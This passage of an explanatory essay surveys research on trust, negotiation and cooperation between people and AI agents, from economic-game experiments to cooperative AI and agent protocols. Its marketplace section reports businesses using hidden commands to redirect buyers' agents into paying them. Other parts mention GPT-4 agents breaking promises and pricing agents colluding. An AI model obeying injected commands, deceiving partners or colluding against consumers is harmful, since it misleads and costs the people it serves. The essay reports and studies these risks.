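| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

People trusted the AI to cooperate about as much as they trusted a person, and none of the differences in expectation was statistically significant. First players were just as willing to pass the decision to the AI. The largest gap in cooperation appeared when people knew that their partner had already trusted them. Three quarters of second players returned a person's trust, but only a third returned the AI's.

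In the Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative partner scores more than the partner but less than they would have by cooperating. People cooperated with the AI in this game about as often as with a person, which helps to rule out another explanation, that people simply want to beat machines. They treated the AI worse mainly where they could gain by doing so. Participants also reported guilt about exploiting people but not about exploiting the AI.

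This makes trusting the second player a poor choice for a program that plays first. Ending the game earns 30 points, while passing the decision earns an average of about 53 if 75 per cent of second players cooperate, but about 24 if 34 per cent do. A program built on the assumption that people will treat it as they treat each other will pass, and earn less on average than if it had ended the game. A program that has learned the true rate will end the game, so even the people who would have cooperated get 30 points instead of 70.

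*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, a 2025 study by the same group, compared 600 new participants in Japan with 604 from earlier experiments in the United States. The Americans cooperated less with AI than with people in the trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the Japanese cooperated equally with both. Because the American data are older, changing attitudes to AI may account for part of the difference. A program that has learned how often people in one country return its trust could still badly misjudge people in another.

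### Language models as partners

A language model can often make decisions for a person who has something to lose. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, a 2025 study, people played five games, including a trust game and an ultimatum game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other accepts the division or leaves both with nothing. Sometimes the other player had openly handed the decision to an AI, and sometimes the AI took over at random. In all five games, people who knew they were facing an AI's decision made choices that lowered payoffs, compared with people who faced a human's decision.

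PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports that the AI was ChatGPT and that the researchers also tried versions adjusted to the user's personality. People apparently didn't treat the AI's decisions like a person's, even when there was a person behind it. This matters for programs with owners. If a traveller's program books a room and the manager gives it away because "it's only a program", the traveller is left without a bed.

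Wang and colleagues found an exception in an experiment with 1,152 participants, mostly Chinese university students, who played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a new partner each round. Before every choice, each player sent two messages in their own words. The results below come from the half of the participants who knew whether their partners were people or machines. The machines ran on GPT-4 with three kinds of instructions. "Cooperative" agents aimed to help their partner, "selfish" ones to maximise their own points, and "fair" ones to balance both sides' interests with a slight preference for their own.

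People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with both the selfish agents and the cooperative ones, even though the cooperative agents always kept their promises and participants rated them as more trustworthy than human partners. This is strong evidence that people can consider a machine reliable and still exploit it.

All three kinds of agent often reached agreements with people to cooperate, and the fair agents did so more often than human partners. But participants broke their promises to every kind of agent more often than they broke promises to people. They still cooperated with the fair agents as often as with people, since more agreements can offset more broken promises. To take invented figures, 70 agreements in 100 meetings with 80 per cent of promises kept would produce 56 cooperative choices, and so would 80 agreements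 with 70 per cent kept.

The fair agents also broke some of their promises. Of the three kinds of agent, people cooperated most with those that occasionally broke promises. This evidence is too weak to justify programming an agent to do so, because the agents differed in other ways too. The researchers suggest that people respond to a partner that cooperates but is ready to stop when others do not. A program could do this honestly by making its promise conditional from the start.

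The design may have made the cooperative agents easy to exploit. Each participant met ten agents with the same instructions, so people could learn in the early rounds that the agents always cooperated, and then defect without risk. In a longer relationship, the same agent could respond to a defection.

GPT-4 was three years old when the study appeared. The researchers also ran simulations without human participants, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and in these too fair agents occasionally broke promises. Newer models have since replaced all three. The figures are best read as a record of how students responded to one early model. The pattern of broken promises is harder to attribute to a fault in the model, since Kiesler and her colleagues had found a similar pattern with far simpler computers.

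### Bargaining with software agents

People seem less inclined to exploit a generous machine when generosity requires little sacrifice and they will meet the machine again. In a paper for *The First International Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Multiagent Systems* (2009), Arlette van Wissen, Virginia Dignum and Jurriaan van Diggelen had 30 students bargain over coloured chips. Each player needed chips of the right colours to cross a board to a goal. In every round, one player proposed an exchange and the other accepted or refused.

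Each student played ten rounds with each of four partners: an altruistic agent, an egoistic one, a reciprocal one and another person. The reciprocal agent kept a "favour balance", which began at 1, rose with every helpful act by its partner and fell with every unhelpful one. It behaved altruistically while the balance was above 0 and egoistically otherwise. Some students knew what their partners were, some had false information and some had none.

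Students tended to help the altruistic agent and did not fully exploit it. They were less helpful to the egoistic agent, and often thought it was human. More than a third of them rated it at least partly cooperative because it sometimes gave away chips without asking for anything in return, although these chips were useless to the person who received them. The researchers say they would need more participants to establish their results statistically.

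Players earned 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step, so accepting a two-step detour to help a partner lowered a player's score by only 2 points. The software carried out every agreed exchange, so nobody could accept a deal and then break it. The experiment therefore shows how people bargain with agents but not whether they keep agreements with them.

The same is true of the 259 people who negotiated with language models in the study by Vaccaro and colleagues, where a negotiation ended once the two sides had agreed. Companies already use such agents with suppliers. Wang and colleagues mention that Pactum's agents negotiate with human vendors for Walmart and close deals in days instead of weeks or months. Speed is a benefit, but it is not evidence that vendors feel bound to the agent, because a vendor who signs also has a contract with Walmart and probably wants to sell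 to it again.

### Trust without obligation

In the American trust game, people expected the AI to cooperate, and many exploited it for that reason. People who argue that cooperation needs negotiation and trust usually treat trust as the difficult part, and think cooperation should follow once each side expects it from the other. The game suggests that a program also has to judge how people behave towards programs, since their reputation for honesty among other people may be a poor guide.

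Baier's distinction between trust and reliance fits these results well. Many participants relied on the program to play its part but apparently did not think they could let it down. Talk still helped, perhaps because it let both sides settle on the same plan, which does not require a sense of duty to the other side.

A designer can change people's incentives instead of their feelings, using the fines and repeated dealings described earlier. These can deter even someone who has no scruples about how they treat machines. S#'s threats served this purpose, and it could carry them out in later rounds.

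The sums in these games were small. Karpus and colleagues paid 2 cents a point, so a second player who exploited the AI made an extra 60 cents. The students in Wang and colleagues' study earned an average of about 63 yuan for the whole session, including 15 for turning up. Higher stakes would increase the temptation to cheat, but might also make people think harder about whom they were hurting. The games also lacked most of what restrains people in business, such as courts, customer reviews and the wish to be seen as honest.

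There is some similar evidence from outside the laboratory. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that drivers are more likely to deny the right of way at a junction to an automated car than to a car with a human driver. No money or promises are involved. Drivers may feel less guilty about pushing in front of an automated car, but they may also think it is safer because they expect the car to brake.

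## From early agent models to cooperative AI

Early researchers mostly treated negotiation and trust as separate problems. Rosenschein and Zlotkin's agents bargain over terms without assessing whether the other side will keep them. Marsh's agents usually decide only whether to accept a partner, not on what terms. From 2003, Sarvapali Ramchurn, Nicholas Jennings and colleagues built models that combine the two, so that an agent's trust in a partner changes the terms it asks for.

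### Trust in the terms of a deal

In these models, an agent records how well a partner has kept each part of past contracts, such as the price or the delivery date, and combines this record with the partner's reputation. If its trust is low, the agent can look for another partner, insist on better terms, or ask for extra terms such as a guarantee. Ramchurn and colleagues write in their survey that trust should guide how, when and with whom an agent interacts. They use the word "trust" only where the partner could gain by defecting.

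Suppose a shop's program wants a delivery worth 100 pounds to its owner and will accept only a deal with an expected value of at least 60 pounds, because it can get that much elsewhere. If it pays in advance, a deal with a partner it trusts at 0.9 is worth 90 pounds minus the price, so it can pay up to 30. With a partner it trusts at 0.7, it can pay only 10. Other terms change these limits:

| Terms | Highest price at a trust of 0.9 | Highest price at a trust of 0.7 |
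|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | 30 | 10 |
| Payment only on delivery | 33.33 | 14.29 |
| Payment in advance, with 50 in compensation for a failed delivery | 35 | 25 |

The guarantee raises the limit by 5 pounds for the trusted partner and by 15 for the doubtful one, so it matters most where trust is low. It can make a deal possible when the seller knows it is more reliable than the program estimates. Suppose each attempt at delivery costs the seller 20 pounds. Without a guarantee, the program will not pay that much to a partner it trusts at 0.7. With one, it will pay up to 25 pounds. A seller that expects to fail three times in ten needs at least 35 pounds, because the guarantee costs it 15 on average. But if the seller knows that it fails only once in 20 deliveries, the guarantee costs it 2.50 on average, and both sides gain from any price between 22.50 and 25.

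When a program doubts a seller, offering it less money has a drawback. An honest seller that spends 20 pounds on a delivery will refuse an advance payment of 10, but a seller that never means to deliver will accept it. If the seller accepts, the program should therefore trust it less than before, which means that even 10 pounds was too much to offer.

Dash, Ramchurn and Jennings (2004), in *Trust-Based Mechanism Design*, built trust into the rules of the market instead. An ordinary auction for a contract favours the lowest bid, even if the bidder often fails. In their scheme, agents also report how often each bidder has succeeded, and the rule selects the bidder with the highest expected value after costs. Suppose a job is worth 100 pounds. A bidder that charges 30 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time yields 60 pounds on average, so the rule prefers it to one that charges 20 and succeeds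 70 per cent of the time, which yields 50. The payments give agents a reason to report their costs truthfully, as in a second-price auction. The rule still depends on the agents' experience of one another, so it combines trust in individual agents with trust in the system.

Other researchers let their agents learn how to treat one another instead of giving them a formula for trust. Ramchurn and colleagues describe a 2001 simulation by Wu and Sun in which sellers bid for contracts. When the other agents always cooperated, sellers learned to exploit them. The cooperative agents then learned to play Tit for Tat, and the exploitative sellers learned that returning cooperation earned more in the long run. Most later work on cooperation between AI systems also let agents learn how to behave.

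### The case for cooperative AI

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and a group based mainly at the AI company DeepMind named the later work "cooperative AI" and set out a research programme for it. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) define the field as research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Several of them argued for it more briefly in *Nature* in 2021.

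They argued that machine learning had concentrated on the wrong games. Its best-known successes, in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, came in contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. To check this, they used keywords to classify papers on interaction between agents, then counted how often researchers in different fields cited each kind. Work on pure conflict received about 10 to 15 per cent of these citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning, compared with 2 per cent in economics and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research. Keywords classify papers only roughly, but the gap is large.

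Pure conflict is also rare among possible games. If two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and the players have some common interest in the vast majority of them. This count gives an obscure game the same weight as the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it does not show how often each game occurs in life. The better argument is that when there are three players, at least two of them can usually gain by working together, even if only against the third.

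Dafoe and colleagues distinguish cooperative AI from the problem of making an AI system do what its owner wants. They call the relation between a person and their own assistant "vertical", because the person's wishes take priority. "Horizontal" problems arise between parties whose wishes all count. The traveller's relation to the travel program is vertical, while the program's dealings with the hotel are horizontal. They take each party's preferences as given and ask how the parties can do better together. Rosenschein and his colleagues asked the same question after they gave up the assumption of shared goals.

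### Understanding and communication

Dafoe and colleagues name four capacities that cooperation may need, and illustrate each with a small game.

Understanding means taking account of the consequences of actions and of what others will do, want and believe. In the paper's example, two researchers must each choose one of two topics. The first is happy with either topic as long as they work together, while the second prefers topic A whatever the first does. If the first researcher knows this, both choose A; otherwise the first may choose B and they lose the chance to collaborate. Given the example's payoffs, the first should choose A only if the second is more than about 52 per cent likely to do so. Genesereth and colleagues used the same reasoning in 1986, when they let an agent predict the choice of another agent whose best option is the same whatever the first does.

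An agent may also need to know what others believe about its own beliefs. Marsh left such beliefs out of his formulas because there can always be a further belief about each one. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that two or three levels of these beliefs may be enough for people in practice. They also note that more reasoning can make cooperation worse. Players who reason back from a known last round defect immediately, as in the exchange by instalments, while players who cannot reason that far may cooperate for most of the game.

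When a game has two stable outcomes, players need to understand more than each other's payoffs. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 1 each if both hunt a stag, a hunter who tries it alone loses 1.2, and anyone who hunts a hare gets 0. Each should hunt the stag only if the other is more than about 55 per cent likely to do so. Communication helps here because a hunter who says "stag" and is believed does best by hunting it.

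Talk is less useful when the speakers want different outcomes. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants to go straight while the other swerves. Both will announce that they are going straight, and either may pretend not to have heard. The same problem arises when the postmen in Rosenschein and Zlotkin's theory lie about their letters. Dafoe and colleagues mention two remedies. Designers can write rules that reward honesty, or agents can send "costly signals", which are actions that a dishonest party would lose too much by imitating. The seller's guarantee above is such a signal, because it costs an unreliable seller six times as much as a reliable one.

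### Commitment and institutions

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players already know all the payoffs, so better understanding and more talk don't remove the reason to defect, but commitment can. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose agent A binds itself to cooperate whatever B does. B then gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so A's commitment only makes A easier to exploit. If A instead binds itself to cooperate if and only if B does, B gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates.

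Conditional commitments are harder to make because the agent has to bind itself to a pattern of behavior rather than a single action. Dafoe and colleagues cite an agreement among American states to award their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote. Each state's promise takes effect only if enough other states make the same promise, so no state has to act alone.

They list four ways to make a promise binding, which are a reputation that the agent would lose by breaking it, a third party that makes the decision, a contract, and hardware or software that carries out the promise automatically. A self-driving car might also carry a tamper-proof recorder to provide reliable evidence after an accident. Rosenschein and Genesereth assumed in 1984 that deals were binding, whereas here how to make them binding becomes a research topic.

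Institutions are the rules, norms and organisations that shape what everyone does, from conventions to courts and voting systems. File-sharing networks show how one may develop. Users at first refuse to share with people who give nothing in return, and the designers later build this rule into the software by slowing downloads for anyone who does not contribute.

The researchers place trust under this last heading. They treat a good reputation as a form of collateral and discuss systems that collect and publish ratings. Marsh instead represented trust as a number inside the agent, which the agent consults before it acts. In the agenda, an agent's beliefs about its partner belong mainly to understanding, while the partner's reasons to behave well belong to commitment and institutions. This division helps designers because each part requires different work. But it leaves no obvious place for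 deciding whether to rely on this partner for this task now, which Marsh and Castelfranchi and Falcone treat as the central decision.

### Debts to the earlier research

| Capacity | Earlier counterpart | Earlier authors whom Dafoe and colleagues cite |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Predicting a rational partner; beliefs about ability and willingness | Castelfranchi and Falcone, but in the discussion of institutions |
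| Communication | Bidding and concession protocols | Smith; Rosenschein and Zlotkin |
| Commitment | Binding deals, penalties, repeated play | Axelrod, on repeated play; otherwise mostly economists and political scientists |
| Institutions | Social laws, reputation systems | Shoham and Tennenholtz; Ramchurn and colleagues |

Dafoe and colleagues knew much of the earlier work. They trace their subject back to multi-agent systems and, before that, to distributed AI. They also credit the computer scientist Sarit Kraus, who argued in 1997 that researchers should study agents with mixed motives as well as those with a common interest. The works they cite on trust between people and machines include *People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*, which anticipates what Karpus and colleagues found.

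The main argument, however, came from other sources. The researchers describe themselves as "especially impressed by and immersed in" deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which programs improve by trial and error. They wanted training environments where cooperation is necessary for success, hard but possible to learn, and easy to measure. They hoped that agents would learn what to do, whereas an early DAI researcher would have written a protocol or a formula. Their account of why cooperation fails comes largely from game theory and from political scientists who study war, such as James Fearon.

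Their reference list does not include Marsh, so it gives no evidence that he influenced them directly. His influence is easier to document among researchers who model trust. Pant and Yu describe his thesis as foundational, and Sharma and colleagues cite it as the work that turned trust into a continuous value based on past experience. Both papers date from 2025 or later, and both model trust in a form similar to Marsh's.

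### Risks among language-model agents

In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues thought that building common ground between people and machines might be the hardest part of communication. Agents that had learned to talk to one another through trial and error often used codes that nobody else could read. Agents built on language models can use ordinary language with people and with one another, which removes much of that problem but does not give them a reason to keep their promises.

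Lewis Hammond and colleagues surveyed the dangers in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Several researchers worked on both this report and the 2020 agenda. They sort failures by what the agents want:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal get in one another's way, like two cars that swerve to the same side.
- Conflict: agents with partly different goals fail to reach an agreement that would have been better for all of them.
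- Collusion: agents cooperate when people would prefer them not to.

The report then lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely. Agents may have unequal information, and they may be unable to make credible commitments or trust one another. These first two conditions correspond closely to premises of the older argument for negotiation and trust. Competition may favour agents with undesirable traits. Errors may spread through networks of agents, and agents that react to one another may set off sudden swings, as automated traders can in a market. A group may develop goals or abilities that no member has alone. Finally, having many agents gives attackers new openings.

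Marsh's tests used 21 agents on a board, and Rosenschein and Zlotkin usually considered two, so neither could have shown what happens when thousands of copies of one model deal with one another. The list surveys possible risks but gives no estimate of how likely each one is.

### A simulated market

Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested language models as buyers and sellers in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). Customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, compare proposals and pay, while businesses' agents answer and make offers. All the customers and businesses are artificial. In the main experiments, 100 customers dealt with 300 businesses, for example to order particular dishes from one with particular amenities.

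The strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only when the search tool showed them the right businesses. Results got worse as the market grew and the search became less accurate. More options did not reliably help, partly because most agents contacted only a few of the businesses they found.

All the models also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of better quality. A manager in Smith's Contract Net avoids this problem by comparing bids before it awards the work. A marketplace could do the same for language models by holding back all proposals until a fixed time. It would also have to show them in random order, in case the models preferred whatever was listed first. Without such a rule, a business has more reason to invest in speed than in a better meal or a lower price.

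The researchers also let some businesses manipulate customers' agents with false credentials, invented popularity or hidden commands. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the attacks, while hidden commands led GPT-4o and some smaller models to send their payments to the dishonest businesses. Companies have since released stronger models, so these rankings are out of date, and the attacks themselves are a better guide to what a buyer's agent needs. A careful estimate of a seller's honesty doesn't help an agent that treats every message from the seller as an instruction to follow.

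### What agent protocols establish

Agents from different companies also need a common way to connect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives agents a standard way to use outside tools and data. In 2025, Google announced Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents. Each agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills and how others can connect to it and prove who they are. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, lets a user sign a statement of what an agent may buy, so a seller can check that the user authorised the purchase.

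Suppose the travel program and the hotel's program use all of these. The travel program can check that it is dealing with the hotel's own program. The hotel can check that the traveller has allowed the program to spend 80 pounds on a room. Both can confirm that the payment went through. None of this shows that the hotel will keep the room if another guest offers more. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, the card contains the hotel's own claim about competence, and the protocols provide no evidence of willingness or persistence.

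Sharma and colleagues also distinguish between controlling access and judging behavior, in their case for tools in mobile networks. They note that MCP is by design not a security protocol and leaves permission to separate servers. Access control systems allow or deny each request an agent makes, while judging behavior requires a series of observations and a graded response, such as limiting a tool to low-risk jobs. They call identity and permission prerequisites for trust based on behavior, which seems right, since a record of good conduct is useless if anyone can claim it. They are arguing for their own standard, but the distinction does not depend on whether the industry adopts it.

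These protocols can still make cheating less attractive, because signed records help a victim prove a claim. If the records raise a cheating hotel's chance of being fined from one in ten to one in two, a fine one-fifth as large is enough to deter it. But somebody still has to run the court or complaints office that imposes the fine.

### Cooperation that harms other people

Cooperation is not always good, as Gambetta's examples of monopolies and robbers show. Marsh notes Gambetta's conclusion that we should look for "the optimal mixture of cooperation and competition". Gambetta added that competition also needs some trust, because rivals have to rely on one another to keep to certain rules. For example, two hotels can compete fiercely on price as long as neither expects the other to sabotage it.

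A price-fixing agreement shows how much harm successful cooperation can do. Suppose 100 travellers need rooms that cost 50 pounds each to provide. Half of them would pay up to 100 pounds and half up to 70. If the hotels compete and charge 55 pounds, everyone books, the hotels make a total profit of 500 pounds, and the travellers together pay 3,000 pounds less than they would have been willing to pay. If the hotels' programs agree to charge 95 pounds, only 50 travellers book. The hotels' profit rises by 1,750 pounds to 2,250, while the travellers' gain falls by 2,750 pounds to 250.

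Each hotel could win more guests by charging slightly less than 95, so the hotels face a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Frequent dealings, reliable reputations and quick detection of defectors help agents sustain cooperation, but they also help them keep the price high. A regulator may therefore want sellers' programs to trust one another less. Secret discounts, for example, make it harder for a cartel to see who has broken the agreement.

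Dafoe and colleagues cite research suggesting that pricing programs may increase the risk of collusion even when they do not communicate explicitly. They also observe that the capacities that support cooperation can be used for coercion. An agent that understands its partner also knows the partner's weaknesses, and the ability to make binding promises also allows an agent to make binding threats. In the game of Chicken, a driver who can commit to going straight avoids the crash by forcing the other to swerve.

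They answer with the hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate usually benefit people overall, and they give three arguments for it. First, cooperation directly helps those who take part, while any harm to outsiders is indirect. Second, gains in the ability to coerce tend to cancel out when everyone has them, much as chess lessons for all players leave the balance of skill unchanged. Third, larger cooperative groups have tended to succeed in history and in evolution, from single cells to states.

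The first argument is not enough, because in the hotel case the harm to outsiders is larger than the gain to the cooperators. The condition that everyone shares in the gains is therefore important. If travellers' programs could also join together and refuse to pay more than 60 pounds, the hotels would have a reason to lower the price. The second argument depends on the same condition, and Zhu and colleagues' experiments suggest that it may not hold, because owners of stronger models got better terms from owners of weaker ones. The historical argument is hard to test, because unsuccessful large groups have left less evidence. The researchers describe the question as open.

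Dafoe and colleagues ask whether researchers could favour abilities that are more useful for cooperation than for coercion. They suggest that commitments that need everyone's consent, such as contracts, may be safer than those one party can make alone, such as threats. Favouring such contracts would protect a traveller from a hotel that tried to dictate terms, but not from two hotels that agreed to fix their prices, because both hotels would consent.
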